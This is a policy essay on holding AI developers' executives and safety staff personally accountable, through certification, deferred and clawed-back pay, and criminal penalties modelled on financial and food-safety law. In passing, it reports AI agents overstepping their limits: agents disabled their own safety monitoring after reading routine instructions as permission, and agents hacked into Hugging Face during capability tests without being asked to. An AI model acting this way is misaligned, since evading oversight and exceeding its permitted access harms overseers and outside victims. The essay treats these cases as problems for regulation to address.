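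The people already doing these jobs would need time to qualify, or Tarn could lose all its testers on the first day. When FINRA reorganised its categories in 2018, it let many people who were already registered carry on without new exams. That would be too generous here, because the regulator wants to establish whether the current staff are competent. A better precedent is FINRA's rule for operations staff, which lets them work for up to 120 days while they try to pass.

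### The Treasury's objection

The UK government plans to remove certification from legislation, which makes this look like a bad time to copy it. But HSF Kramer point out that the regulators can keep a lighter version in their own rules.

Much of the objection to certification is about how many people it covers. Firms told HM Treasury that the rules applied to junior staff, managers of certified staff and people already covered by other rules, but many wanted to keep checks for high-risk roles. If five to ten US frontier developers each had 40 people in the five roles above, certification would cover 200 to 400 people, compared with about 139,000 in UK finance.

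The complaint that the certificate had become a formality is harder to answer. A small group can certify its own members without properly assessing them as easily as a large one can, perhaps more easily when they all know each other. An outside body should therefore set the exercises for AI staff and watch some candidates take them, even if the employer still issues the certificate.

### Hiring, visas and critics

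Developers recruit from all over the world, and a register would slow that down. Only firms within the UK regime have to give regulatory references. A researcher arriving from a foreign university might have few records through no fault of their own, so a cautious employer might prefer someone local.

Requiring a security clearance would exclude far more people. Thomas notes that foreign nationals cannot obtain the clearances needed for sensitive cyber or biological testing. He is explaining why foreign companies should not join his proposed body, but a foreign engineer at Tarn would face the same obstacle. A regulator could require clearances only for tests that use classified information and rely on references and supervision for other work.

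It could also be riskier for a foreign engineer to disagree with an employer that controls her certificate. In the US, someone on an H-1B work visa generally has up to 60 days after losing a job to find another sponsor or leave the country. If Tarn refuses to renew her certificate, she may have to explain the refusal to every other developer within those 60 days.

Citizens would face some of this pressure too. Suppose Ravi Menon designs Tarn's tests for biological weapons and tells the board that management cut them short. Tarn dismisses him for "poor judgement". Under rules like the UK's, his next employer would have to ask Tarn for a reference, and the dismissal would be relevant to whether he is fit and proper. Tarn could call him difficult, perhaps without lying, and a rival that also dislikes criticism might decide not to risk hiring him.

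This is the most serious objection to certifying AI staff, because a safety regime depends on people like Menon. The FCA treats each case individually, so a fair assessor could consider why Menon was dismissed. But the assessor would be another AI company. The regulator would need to forbid employers from counting a good-faith safety warning against anyone, and let Menon appeal to somebody outside the industry. It should also examine every refusal to certify someone within, say, a year of a complaint.

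Leaving the decision to an industry body would not be enough by itself, because rival companies may share an interest in keeping critics quiet. Thomas proposes a board with a majority of independent members and a right of appeal, first to a government supervisor and then to a federal court. He designed these safeguards for disputes with companies, but a person who could lose their career would need them at least as much.

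### When an AI system does the work

AI systems increasingly do the work that these certificates would cover. "Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September..." (Infobae, October 2026) reports the company's own figure for code contributions. "OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring" (ABC News, October 2026) describes two cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken OpenAI's safety monitoring. Switching off monitoring is one of the five roles in the table. An agent has no employment history, debts or licence to lose, so most of the fitness test does not apply to it.

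If a broker hires an outside company to build a trading algorithm, FINRA requires the broker's employee who directs that company to register. An AI regulator could likewise require a certificate for whoever instructs an AI agent to change a safety system, and forbid agents from making such changes without that person's approval.

Certification works if the person directing an AI agent can examine what it did. An engineer who directs three agents may be able to read their changes, but one who directs 200 probably approves most of them unread, however well he did in his exam. The UK test already covers whether a person has adequate time for the role. For AI staff, the regulator could turn that into a daily limit on how many agents' changes to safety systems one certified person may approve.

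## Can pay be withheld or taken back when safety fails?

Deferring pay lets a company take it back from people who turn out to have done risky jobs badly. Banks in the UK and Australia must hold back part of a senior executive's bonus for years, but copying these rules would have little effect on AI developers because their leaders make most of their money from shares.

### A banker's bonus, year by year

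Suppose Calder Bank awards its head of consumer lending a £1 million bonus in March 2026. Under the PRA's *PS21/25* (2025), the bank must defer at least 40% of the first £660,000 and 60% of anything above that, a total of £468,000. It pays her the remaining £532,000 immediately. If it spreads the deferred part over four years, the minimum allowed, she receives £117,000 each March. At least half of the whole bonus must be in shares or similar instruments, but the table does not include changes in their price.

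| Date | What happens | Paid so far | Still held back |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Calder awards the bonus | £532,000 | £468,000 |
| March 2027 | First instalment | £649,000 | £351,000 |
| March 2028 | Second instalment | £766,000 | £234,000 |
| June 2028 | Calder finds that her lending model has wrongly refused parents since 2025, and freezes the rest | £766,000 | £234,000 |
| March 2029 | Calder withholds the third instalment while it investigates | £766,000 | £234,000 |
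| October 2029 | Calder concludes that she ignored warnings | £766,000 | Up to £234,000 cancelled |

Cancelling the £234,000 is called malus. Calder would have to use clawback to recover any of the £766,000. That is much harder because she has paid tax on the money and may have spent it, and Calder might need to sue her. UK banks must generally be able to claw back a senior manager's bonus for seven years after the award, or ten if an investigation is under way.

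Until October 2025, the deferral period for a well-paid senior manager was seven years, with nothing released until the third year. Under that rule, Calder would have deferred £600,000 of the same bonus and would still have held all of it in June 2028. The regulators first proposed cutting the period to five years. After receiving twenty responses to their consultation, they settled on four years for everyone the rules cover.

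The PRA gave two main reasons. Its analysis showed that banks had discovered 70% of the bad outcomes of risk-taking within four years, but fewer than half within three. It also wanted to bring the UK closer to other countries, so that British banks could compete for staff. The other 30% of bad outcomes surface too late, but the PRA thought other rules made up for this, including its expectation that banks freeze awards during an investigation. Banks can also cut a bonus that someone earned in a different year from the failure.

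Another 2025 change is a more useful model for AI. After a failure, banks must now consider cutting the pay of accountable people further up the management chain. When some respondents asked what a reasonable cut would be, the PRA declined to say because banks differ too much.

Australia's prudential regulator, APRA (2026), lists deferred pay as one of four core sets of obligations under the Financial Accountability Regime. Firms must defer at least 40% of an executive's variable pay for at least four years, unless the deferred amount is A$50,000 or less. According to HSF Kramer, a firm's pay policy must also require a pay cut in proportion to any failure by the executive to meet their accountability duties, and the firm must notify the regulator. The regime has no fines for breaching those duties, so the pay cut serves much of the purpose that a fine would serve elsewhere.

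### The American rule covers accounting errors

The SEC's Rule 10D-1, adopted in 2022, requires companies listed on US stock exchanges to recover some executive pay after correcting their accounts, even if the executives did nothing wrong. It covers pay that depended on a financial measure, such as profit or the share price, in the three financial years before the correction became necessary.

Suppose Tarn, the invented AI developer, is listed on Nasdaq and pays its chief executive $3 million for reaching a profit target. It later finds an accounting error, and on the corrected figures he should have received $2 million. Under the SEC's rule, Tarn must recover the extra $1 million. If instead Tarn's AI agents break into a hospital's computers and Tarn's accounts are correct, the rule doesn't apply and he keeps the full $3 million. A company can adopt a broader policy, but the SEC doesn't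 require one.

The rule also excludes shares that executives receive just for staying in the job, and technology executives get much of their wealth from such shares.

### Does holding back pay make people careful?

Deferral probably reduces risk-taking somewhat, though researchers have trouble separating its effect from that of the other rules banks faced after 2008. Kleymenova and Tuna (2021), in *Regulation of Compensation and Systemic Risk*, found that after the UK's pay rules took effect, the country's banks contributed less to the risk of a wider financial crisis and more of their chief executives left voluntarily.

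Laboratory experiments avoid the problem of overlapping rules, but they use small sums and volunteers. In an experiment for the Bank of England, published in 2018, Harris, Tanaka and Soane had people choose how much risk to take under different bonus schemes. The threat of losing a bonus made people more cautious when the bonus rose in proportion to results. The effect weakened or disappeared when they had to reach a target to earn a bonus. The threat may therefore do less to restrain executives who are paid for reaching a certain market value.

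In *The Economics of Deferral and Clawback Requirements* (2022), Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp modelled how a bank's shareholders would rewrite a manager's contract in response to such requirements. They concluded that moderate deferral can help in some conditions, but very strict deferral backfires. People value money less the longer they have to wait for it, so a long delay makes incentives expensive for the bank, which may then accept less careful work.

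Banks have raised fixed pay in response to bonus rules. The clearest evidence concerns the EU's cap on bonuses, rather than rules for withholding or taking back pay. The cap took effect in 2014, and the UK abolished it in 2023. Colonnello, Koetter and Wagner found that banks raised executives' fixed pay to compensate for the cap, and found no sign that the banks became safer. Less pay was at risk because a bank cannot cancel last year's salary. The PRA hopes that its shorter deferral periods will encourage banks to move pay back into bonuses, which they can cut through malus. This is plausible, but shorter deferral also means that banks hold each bonus for less time.

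Banks sometimes use these powers. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation between countries, has reported that they mostly cut the current year's bonus, use malus less often and rarely use clawback. The best-known case is Wells Fargo, whose staff had opened millions of accounts without customers' permission. In September 2016, after a hostile Senate hearing, its chief executive, John Stumpf, gave up $41 million of shares he had not yet received. The following April, the board took back another $28 million he had already received. Newspapers had reported the sales pressure on branch staff almost three years before Stumpf gave up the shares.

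Executives can lose far more in pay than in regulatory fines. Barclays said in 2023 that Jes Staley had forfeited or become ineligible for awards worth £17.8 million, about 16 times the fine he eventually had to pay.

### Microsoft's security bonus

Microsoft is the closest example among large technology companies. In 2023, hackers linked to China used a weakness in Microsoft's systems to read US officials' emails, and a government review board blamed a series of avoidable mistakes by the company. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told Congress in June 2024 that a third of the individual performance part of each top executive's annual bonus would depend on cybersecurity.

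Microsoft's proxy statement that autumn, which told shareholders what executives earned, disclosed that Satya Nadella, the chief executive, had asked the board to reduce his cash bonus because of the security failures. The board paid him $5.2 million instead of about $10.7 million. His total pay still rose to $79.1 million, mostly in shares, which was about 6.5% less than he would have received without the cut.

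*Microsoft says Stripe's Collison brings 'deep expertise in technology'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Nadella's latest pay fell slightly to $90.6 million and attributes the fall to weaker revenue from the Xbox games business. Security may also have affected his bonus, but shareholders can't tell much about how much from such a large total.

There is no well-known case of a frontier developer tying a fixed share of executive pay to AI safety. In *Anthropic's 7 cofounders are splitting $200 billion almost evenly*, Gerut (2026) reports from the company's stock market filing that Dario and Daniela Amodei each earn a salary of $1.4 million. Each also received about 2.9 million stock units in 2026, which turn into shares in quarterly instalments over several years if they stay at the company. Gerut mentions no safety condition. As a listed company, Anthropic must have a policy for recovering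 executive pay that meets the SEC's rule, but the rule doesn't cover awards that depend only on staying at the company.

SpaceX, which owns xAI, gave Elon Musk two awards totalling 1.3 billion shares, both tied to the company's market value. According to Gerut, one also depends on a human colony on Mars and the other on data centres in space. A condition about AI safety would be no harder to define than the one about Mars.

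### Two per cent of a fortune

Suppose Tarn defers a $10 million bonus for its chief executive, who already owns $500 million of its shares. If releasing a model two months early would raise the share price by 5%, his shares would gain $25 million, leaving him $15 million ahead even if he were certain to lose the bonus.

The bonus would matter even less to some real executives. Each of Anthropic's seven founders holds between 231 million and 244 million shares. Anthropic (2026) priced its stock market flotation in November at $83 a share, which makes each founder's stake worth roughly $19 billion to $20 billion. $10 million would be about 0.05% of that.

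Large shareholders lose money when their company has a disaster, which gives them some reason to be careful. But the share price reflects the company's losses, and most of the harm may fall on other people. The price can also rise for years before anything goes wrong. Sam Altman told a Senate hearing in 2023 that he owned no shares in OpenAI and drew only enough salary to cover his health insurance, which would leave the company almost no pay to defer.

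To have much effect on Tarn's chief executive, the company would have to hold back his shares. Suppose he places a fifth of them, worth $100 million, with an independent trustee who can cancel them after a serious safety failure. He would then expect to lose money on the early release only if he thought the chance of forfeiture was above about one in four. That still leaves him willing to take a lot of risk. If the trustee held all his shares, the threshold would fall to about one in twenty.

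A US law that simply confiscated shares an executive already owns would probably fail in court. A company could more easily attach conditions to new awards, and a regulator that approved senior appointments could require executives to place shares with a trustee as a condition of holding the post. Either arrangement would need to stop the executive from insuring himself against the loss or borrowing against the shares. It would also need to address rival developers, which could offer to replace whatever he forfeits if he joins them. UK banks face the same problem, and the rules there let the old employer's malus, its power to cut awards not yet paid out, still apply after a new employer has bought out a banker's awards.

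Cancelling the shares of Anthropic's founders would partly punish charities, because each founder has pledged to give 80% of their stock to philanthropy, though the pledges are not legally binding. The founders could also lose a great deal of money without losing power if a forfeiture policy covered only ordinary shares. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), their joint company holds a single special share with 50.1% of the votes on general matters and no economic value.

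### How long is long enough?

The PRA could choose four years because it had records of how long bank failures take to surface. Nobody has comparable records for AI. The Hugging Face break-in came to light within days, but somebody might use a model to design a weapon years after its release. Investigators might never find out which model that person used, especially if they used several.

A fixed period therefore suits AI badly. Tarn could instead hold the shares linked to a model until, say, two years after it withdrew the model, and for at least four years. That wouldn't work for a model whose weights anyone can download, since Tarn could never withdraw it. For such a model, Tarn could reasonably hold the shares for ten years, the longest period that the Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards wanted for bankers.

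But executives value pay less the longer they have to wait for it. An executive who discounts the future at 10% a year values $1 million due in four years at about $683,000 today, and $1 million due in ten years at about $386,000. Tarn would have to make up the difference with more shares, or move his pay into salary. A long period makes sense for a few people who approve releases and already have enormous stakes, but much less sense for an engineer who needs to buy a house.

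### What should cost an executive money?

Harm alone is a poor trigger for withholding or taking back pay. The harm may occur after the shares have been released, and executives who took the same risk would lose everything or nothing depending on luck. Tying pay to harm also gives a company a reason not to investigate whether its model was involved.

A broken commitment is easier to prove than harm and is usually discovered sooner. If Tarn's safety framework requires a test and Tarn releases the model without running it, the board can cancel shares the same month, whether or not anyone is hurt. The version of the framework in force when training began should apply, as with reasonable steps.

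Lateness is even easier to establish, since it mostly involves comparing two dates, but the first date is hard to choose. OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack within days of tracing it, but more than three weeks after the June alert. If pay depended on how soon disclosure followed the first serious internal alert, executives would have a reason to find out quickly what an alert meant. They would also have a reason to make the alarms less sensitive, so someone who does not share the bonus should set the sensitivity.

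Rewarding good safety figures is riskier than punishing specific failures. Transocean owned the Deepwater Horizon, the drilling rig that exploded in the Gulf of Mexico in April 2010, killing 11 people, nine of them Transocean employees. A quarter of its executives' annual bonus depended on safety. The following spring, the company told shareholders that 2010 had been "the best year in safety performance in our company's history" and paid the executives part of the safety bonus. After a public outcry, its senior executives gave that money to a fund for the victims' families.

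Transocean's figures were real, but one of its main measures was the rate of recordable injuries, which counts a death and a cut that needs stitches as one injury each. Across a large company, a fall in minor accidents can easily outweigh one explosion. An AI developer that paid executives for reducing the number of incidents could make the same mistake, because a drop of hundreds of harmless errors would outweigh one escape by its agents. Its staff would also soon learn that reporting an incident cost their bosses money.

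When UK banks decide a senior manager's bonus, they must now consider how well that person dealt with problems the supervisor had asked them to fix. The PRA announced this requirement with the 2025 changes, and it gives banks a measure that executives cannot set for themselves. An AI regulator could tell Tarn to monitor all its hacking tests by June and expect the responsible executive's bonus to reflect whether it did. Some respondents warned the PRA that this could become a "tick-list". It might, but a supervisor's list is harder for executives to game than one they write themselves.

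Helen Brandt, Tarn's head of safety, needs different pay terms from the chief executive. If most of her wealth is in Tarn's shares, she loses money whenever she delays a release. UK banks must pay risk and compliance staff according to how well they meet their own objectives, regardless of how the business they check performs. Tarn could pay her mostly in cash and defer some of that cash. It should not cut her pay for a failure she had reported in time.

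At most companies, the board decides whether a trigger has been met. Directors who owe their seats to a founder are unlikely to cancel the founder's shares. Anthropic partly addresses this by letting trustees with no financial interest in the company elect most of its directors. At other companies, a regulator might need the power to freeze awards while it investigates. A freeze does not require anyone to prove fault first, but it should have a time limit.

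## Would personal penalties prevent a catastrophe?

Personal penalties could make AI executives more careful, mainly if the law punishes breaches of procedure that a regulator can discover before they cause harm. A penalty that applies only after a catastrophe deters much less, however harsh it is, because an executive can assume the catastrophe will probably never happen.

### How large would the penalty have to be?

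The economist Gary Becker set out the basic theory of deterrence in *Crime and Punishment* (1968). Someone who weighs the consequences will break a rule if the gain is larger than the penalty multiplied by the chance of suffering it.

Suppose Tarn's chief executive would make $50 million by releasing a model before its safety tests are finished. The chance of a disaster is 1 in 1,000. If one happened, the authorities would have a 50% chance of punishing him, since they would have to trace the harm to Tarn's model and prove his part in it. His chance of punishment is therefore 1 in 2,000, and the penalty would have to exceed $100 billion to outweigh his gain. That is about five times the value of each Anthropic founder's shares at the flotation price.

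If the law punished the executive for skipping the tests, whether or not anyone was harmed, and inspectors caught one in five lapses, a penalty of just over $250 million would be enough to deter him.

| What the law punishes | His chance of punishment | Penalty that cancels a $50 million gain |
|---|---|---|
| A disaster, if he thinks the chance of one is 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 200,000 | $10 trillion |
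| A disaster, if he thinks the chance of one is 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 2,000 | $100 billion |
| Skipped tests, if inspectors catch one case in five | 1 in 5 | $250 million |
| Skipped tests, if inspectors catch four cases in five | 4 in 5 | $62.5 million |

This calculation leaves out conscience and reputation. It also counts a tiny chance of ruin only as its expected loss, though many people would pay much more than that to avoid it. But the gap between $100 billion and $250 million is so wide that more realistic assumptions would probably not close it.

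Even $250 million is far more than financial regulators take from individuals. Jes Staley, for example, had to pay £1.1 million. Judging by the table, better inspection would help more than bigger fines, because catching four lapses in five cuts the necessary penalty by three-quarters. Similarly, Daniel Nagin's review of research on ordinary crime, *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013), found much better evidence that people respond to the likelihood of getting caught than that they respond to the length of the sentence.

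A ban from the industry can also cost an executive more than any fine a regulator is likely to impose. If the chief executive expects to earn $50 million a year for another ten years, a permanent ban would cost him up to $500 million. A one-in-five chance of losing that much is an expected loss of $100 million, twice what he gains from the early release. A ban would deter a founder less, because he would still own his shares.

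Punishing skipped tests prevents disasters only if the tests can detect the danger.

### When nobody can pay

Lawyers call a defendant "judgment proof" if he has too little money to pay what a court might order. In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), the economist Steven Shavell showed that such people take too little care, because they pay nothing extra for harm that exceeds their assets.

Tarn's chief executive has $500 million. If a disaster would do $100 billion of damage and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening, the expected harm is $100 million, so society should be willing to spend up to that amount on a precaution that removed the risk. But even if a court were certain to take everything he has after a disaster, his expected loss would be $500,000, so he would have no financial reason to spend more than that on the precaution.

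Prison is the usual penalty for people who can't pay, but it has a similar limit. A 20-year sentence with a 1 in 2,000 chance of being imposed averages out to less than four days in prison. Most people would dread that chance more than four days in prison, though probably not enough to give up $50 million to avoid it.

In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), Shavell argues that safety rules work better than liability when the people causing harm could not pay for it or would probably escape a lawsuit. Both conditions hold for an AI catastrophe. Liability works better when companies understand the risks better than the regulator does, which is also true of AI. His analysis therefore supports using both rules and liability.

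Courts could deal with many of the disasters that the new AI laws call catastrophic, since prosecutors and judges handle cases involving fifty deaths or $1 billion of damage. An engineered pandemic that killed a tenth of the population, or AI systems that nobody could shut down, might leave no working court to hold the trial. The chief executive could be among the dead, and the threat of a fine won't make him careful if the prospect of his own death does not.

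In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), law professor Gabriel Weil proposed that courts award punitive damages when an AI system causes a modest harm that could easily have been a disaster too large to compensate. Some of the penalty would then come before a catastrophe, and punishment would be more likely because near misses are more common than catastrophes. The company would normally pay these damages, but a regulator could also consider how bad a near miss might have been when deciding how severely to penalise an executive.

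### Executives who think the gamble is good

Some executives may release a model early because they believe it is right. They may expect it to speed up medical research, or think that a less careful rival will otherwise take the lead. These executives tend to think a disaster is very unlikely, so they also discount any penalty that depends on one. A penalty for skipping a test may still deter them, because their optimism about AI gives them no reason to think inspectors won't notice.

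Penalties for disasters could also favour bolder candidates for the top job, just as a duty to certify that a model is safe would. If half of disasters led to prison, a candidate who thinks each release has a 1 in 100 chance of causing a disaster would see about a 5% chance of prison over ten releases. One who puts the chance of disaster at 1 in 100,000 would barely notice the threat. A penalty for skipping tests wouldn't put cautious candidates at this disadvantage, because any candidate could avoid it by running the tests.

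Tarn's board could still dismiss a cautious chief executive and hire a bolder one, or customers could move to a developer that releases sooner. A regulator that approves senior appointments could refuse some of the bolder candidates, but only at companies it regulates. Personal penalties work better if executives at every serious competitor face them.

### When fear makes things worse

An executive who fears punishment too much may hide problems. Suppose Tarn's chief executive discovers in May that his staff skipped a test in March. The penalty is $250 million and the regulator has a one-in-five chance of finding out, so keeping quiet has an expected cost of $50 million. If he would still owe the full $250 million after reporting the skipped test, he will keep quiet.

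Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell's solution, in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (1994), is to set the penalty for someone who reports a violation slightly below the expected penalty for hiding it. In this example, that penalty would be just under $50 million, a discount of a little over 80%. The chief executive then does better by reporting, and the discount barely weakens deterrence, because anyone planning to skip a test still expects to lose about $50 million.

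American aviation regulators go further for honest mistakes. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days to a confidential system run by NASA can generally avoid a fine or suspension, if the violation involved no crime or accident. Regulators give up some penalties but learn about hazards that pilots would otherwise not have reported. An AI regulator could do the same for accidental lapses but should be less lenient about deliberate ones, since a company could otherwise plan to break a rule and confess afterwards.

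The law should reserve the harshest penalty for the worst conduct. If an executive faces 20 years in prison for running an unmonitored test and the same 20 years for lying about it, he has nothing more to lose by lying.

Fear of penalties may also keep able people out of these jobs. Surveys of banks and security chiefs suggest the effect is fairly small, but liability is currently low. A head of safety like Helen Brandt, who earns a good salary but has no large stake in the company, might reasonably refuse a job that could send her to prison for years over an honest mistake about poorly understood science.

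### Bankers with less to lose

The best evidence that personal exposure changes risk-taking comes from nineteenth-century New England. *For Richer, for Poorer* (Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran, 2021) studies banks there between 1867 and 1880. Shareholders, including the managers, could lose more than they had invested if their bank failed.

How much the bankers could lose depended partly on when they had married. Traditionally, a wife's money and other movable property became her husband's when they married, so his creditors could take it. States then passed laws protecting the property of women who married after a certain date, so only bankers who had married earlier put their wives' fortunes at risk along with their own. This gave the researchers something close to an experiment, because few people choose a wedding date based on how much risk they want to take at a bank.

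Banks whose managers married after the change borrowed more relative to their capital. They were also more likely to break lending rules and to keep renewing loans to borrowers in trouble, which hides losses. They lost more capital and deposits in the depression of 1873 to 1878. The effect was largest for bankers whose wives came from relatively wealthy families, as one would expect if the protected money explained it.

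A study of the Great Depression found a similar pattern among shareholders. *Shareholder Liability and Bank Failure* (Aldunate, Jenter and colleagues, 2021) compared about 4,200 state-regulated banks of similar size in neighbouring US states. Some states required shareholders to contribute extra money if their bank failed. In the states that did not, the rate of bank distress was 29% higher.

These studies are good evidence that people take fewer risks with their own money, but the risks were ordinary. Bank failures were common enough for bankers to know people who had been ruined by one, and a banker's household could lose much of what it owned. An AI catastrophe has never happened, and an AI executive could keep billions even after a large fine. The bankers' example therefore supports frequent penalties for smaller failures better than it supports a huge penalty for a catastrophe.

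### Crimes that executives can commit

In 2016, the UK made it a crime for a senior manager to take a decision that causes a bank to fail. The maximum sentence is seven years in prison. Prosecutors must prove that the manager took the decision, agreed to it or failed to prevent it, while aware that it might cause the bank to fail. They must also prove that the manager's conduct fell far below what one could reasonably expect, and that the decision caused the failure.

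There is no public record of anyone being prosecuted for this offence, but few British banks have failed since 2016, so the lack of cases does not prove that the offence is useless. The best-known example is the British arm of Silicon Valley Bank, which the Bank of England sold to HSBC for £1 in March 2023 after trouble that began at its American parent. The offence applies after a disaster and requires proof of what caused it, and the arithmetic above suggests that threats of this kind are weak. A similar offence for AI would be even harder to prove if several models had contributed to the harm.

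American food and drug law is much stricter. Under the "responsible corporate officer" doctrine, prosecutors can convict an executive without proving that he took part in a violation or knew about it. The leading case is *United States v. Park* (1975). John Park ran Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees. Inspectors found rats and mice in its Baltimore warehouse, wrote to him, and later found them there again. Park said he had passed the problem to dependable subordinates. The jury convicted him and the Supreme Court upheld the verdict.

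The Court said prosecutors had to show that Park's position gave him the authority to prevent or correct the violation and that he failed to do so. An executive can defend himself by showing that he was powerless to do either. Park paid a $250 fine, $50 for each of five counts. Later defendants have received harsher sentences. In 2015 a judge sentenced Jack and Peter DeCoster, who ran an Iowa egg company, to three months in prison each after a salmonella outbreak that may have made about 56,000 people ill.

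The Park doctrine would suit AI in two respects. Prosecutors did not have to show that anyone fell ill from Acme's food, only that the company had stored it in a dirty warehouse. The defence of powerlessness would also protect Brandt if the chief executive had refused her the chips for her tests. But the doctrine is severe on people who did not know about a problem. It would be fair to apply it to a clear duty, such as keeping rats out of a food warehouse or monitoring agents that can reach the internet, but much less fair to apply it to a judgement about whether a model is safe.

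The UK's Online Safety Act 2023 gives executives more warning. Ofcom, the regulator, can demand information from an online service and require it to name a senior manager responsible for the reply. If the company commits an offence, for example by giving false information, the named manager also commits one unless he or she took all reasonable steps to prevent it. The maximum sentence is two years in prison. For some duties to protect children, a breach becomes a crime only when the company disobeys an order from Ofcom to fix it. An officer who consented to the disobedience or allowed it through neglect is also guilty.

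An AI regulator could likewise order Tarn to monitor every hacking test from 1 June and prosecute the responsible executive if Tarn ignored the order. The facts would be easy to prove, and nobody could claim to have misunderstood the rule. But the order could come too late, since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face within days of the tests restarting. Foreign companies may also ignore the regulator. Ofcom fined the American message board 4chan £20,000 in October 2025 for failing to answer a request for information, and 4chan's lawyers said it would not pay.

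### The Hawley and Murphy bill

Several American politicians proposed criminal penalties for AI companies in 2026, and some want executives to go to prison. The most prominent proposal is the AI Agent Accountability Act, which Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced on 1 October. In a news release carried by Targeted News Service, Murphy promised to make developers "Prioritize Safety or Face Prison Time".

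The bill would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026) reports that a developer would face criminal and civil liability if it failed to set up reasonable safeguards against hacking and knew, or should have known, that its agent could hack. People who operate agents would be liable for knowingly letting them cause damage recklessly. Both the federal and state attorneys general could bring cases.

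Existing law is a poor fit for AI agents that hack without being told to. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) explains that prosecutors must show that a defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told senators that the accounts of the Hugging Face attack would read like an indictment with a confession attached if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee". But no employee at OpenAI had asked the agents to attack anyone.

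The new test would remove much of that difficulty. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, so it could hardly deny knowing that they might. A trial would mostly be about whether its safeguards were reasonable. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer interviewed by Johnson, thinks that other developers can't plead ignorance even under the present law, because everyone has now seen several such attacks.

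It is less clear that the bill would reach executives. 葉 reports that Murphy thinks executives could face jail, but the tests apply to "developers" and "operators", and a developer is usually a company. Prosecutors can generally charge an individual who personally took part in a company's crime, but an executive who neglected to have a test monitored might escape charges unless Congress added a rule like the one in *Park* or specified which officer was responsible for the safeguards.

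Leonard Bailey, a former head of the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit, told Johnson that he would not bring a charge under the present law. He also doubted that amending it would help, because such laws are supposed to be technology-neutral. "Should have known" is also a low standard for a serious crime. It resembles ordinary carelessness, whereas Hawley had spoken two days earlier of reckless design, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026).

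Other Republicans at Hawley's hearing worried more about competition with China. Senator Joni Ernst said the US must continue to innovate and not fall behind. Her concern has some merit because American prosecutors could frighten executives in California into delaying a model but could do little to executives in Beijing. It is a stronger argument against penalties that delay every release than against punishing someone who left a hacking test unmonitored. Ohm preferred civil law because intent is hard to prove. Roll Call reports that he urged Congress to adopt strict liability, which makes a developer pay for harm even if it was careful. Courts would not have to decide what anyone knew, but the developer still could not pay for all the damage from a catastrophe.

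### Florida and the other proposals

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, proposed a state law in September 2026 that would punish companies whose AI systems take part in crimes. The Capitolist's *Uthmeier Pushes Legislation on Corporate Liability for AI-Assisted Crimes* (2026) reports that the law would cover any business with practical control over a system's design, training, deployment or safety settings. The penalties would include fines, restitution to victims and court-ordered monitoring. CBS News' *Florida proposes fines, monitorship, and state suspension for AI companies* also lists suspension from the state.

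None of these penalties falls on an executive. Uthmeier acknowledged that "you can't lock up a company" (Perry, 2026, *Uthmeier wants penalties for corporations with AI chatbots that contribute to crimes*). His office did not publish a full text or specify what prosecutors would have to prove about a company's knowledge or intent, so it is hard to tell whether the law would punish only developers that ignored warnings or any developer whose chatbot answered a murderer's question.

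Florida filed a civil suit against both OpenAI and Sam Altman in June, alleging that the company marketed ChatGPT as safe while failing to address internal warnings, according to State AG Report's *AG Uthmeier Proposes Legislation to Make Tech Companies Liable*. In a separate criminal investigation, prosecutors asked OpenAI for charts of its executives, directors and senior managers on three dates in 2024 and 2025, according to *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT*, from the Florida Attorney General's office. A British bank would already have much of that information in its responsibilities map.

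The clearest threat to individuals comes from a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar to ban superintelligent AI. A person who violated its pauses and prohibitions could go to prison for up to 20 years, and a company would face the "corporate death penalty", according to the *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary* from Sanders's office. Prosecutors would not have to wait for a disaster. But the bill would stop the work altogether, so it is a poor guide to supervising executives who are allowed to continue. It was unclear how much support the bill would get, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026).

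| Proposal | Could it punish an executive? | Must harm come first? |
|---|---|---|
| Hawley and Murphy's bill | Murphy says so, but the reported tests are for developers and operators | Usually, though the harm could be a small hack |
| Florida's proposal | No | Yes, a crime in which an AI system took part |
| Sanders and Casar's bill | Yes, with up to 20 years in prison | No |
| FRONTIER bill | Perhaps, for wilfully breaking an emergency order | No |
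| GUARD Act, on chatbots and children | The stated criminal penalties are for companies | No, a chatbot's forbidden conduct is enough |

Senator Hawley's office reports in *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026) that the Senate Judiciary Committee approved the GUARD Act unanimously in April, so senators of both parties will support criminal penalties for AI companies in at least some cases. The penalties in the FRONTIER bill come closest to the size that the deterrence arithmetic implies. The Office of Rep. Trahan puts the civil penalty for breaking an emergency order at up to $10 million per violation per day, and the government could issue a provisional order without notice if the danger were imminent. However, the developer would pay this penalty. All the federal bills will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes them first.

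### Two arguments for personal liability

The economist Dean Baker thinks prosecutors should use existing laws. In Resilience's *If the AI executives are driving drunk, we should nail them* (2026), he argues that AI companies and the people who run them should face heavy damages and possibly jail. He does not trust the Trump administration to regulate AI or prosecute in the public interest, so he looks to the states. He focuses on disasters more likely than human extinction, such as an AI system that hacks a city's traffic lights and causes fatal crashes.

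Courts would survive disasters of that size, so the threat of punishment is more credible than it would be for the end of civilisation. Baker is less convincing about existing law, because prosecutors would still have to prove what a particular executive knew or recklessly ignored. His own comparison with drunk driving suggests a better approach, since the police can arrest a drunk driver who has not hit anyone, without proof that he meant any harm. In most places, an AI executive who skips a required test has committed no comparable offence.

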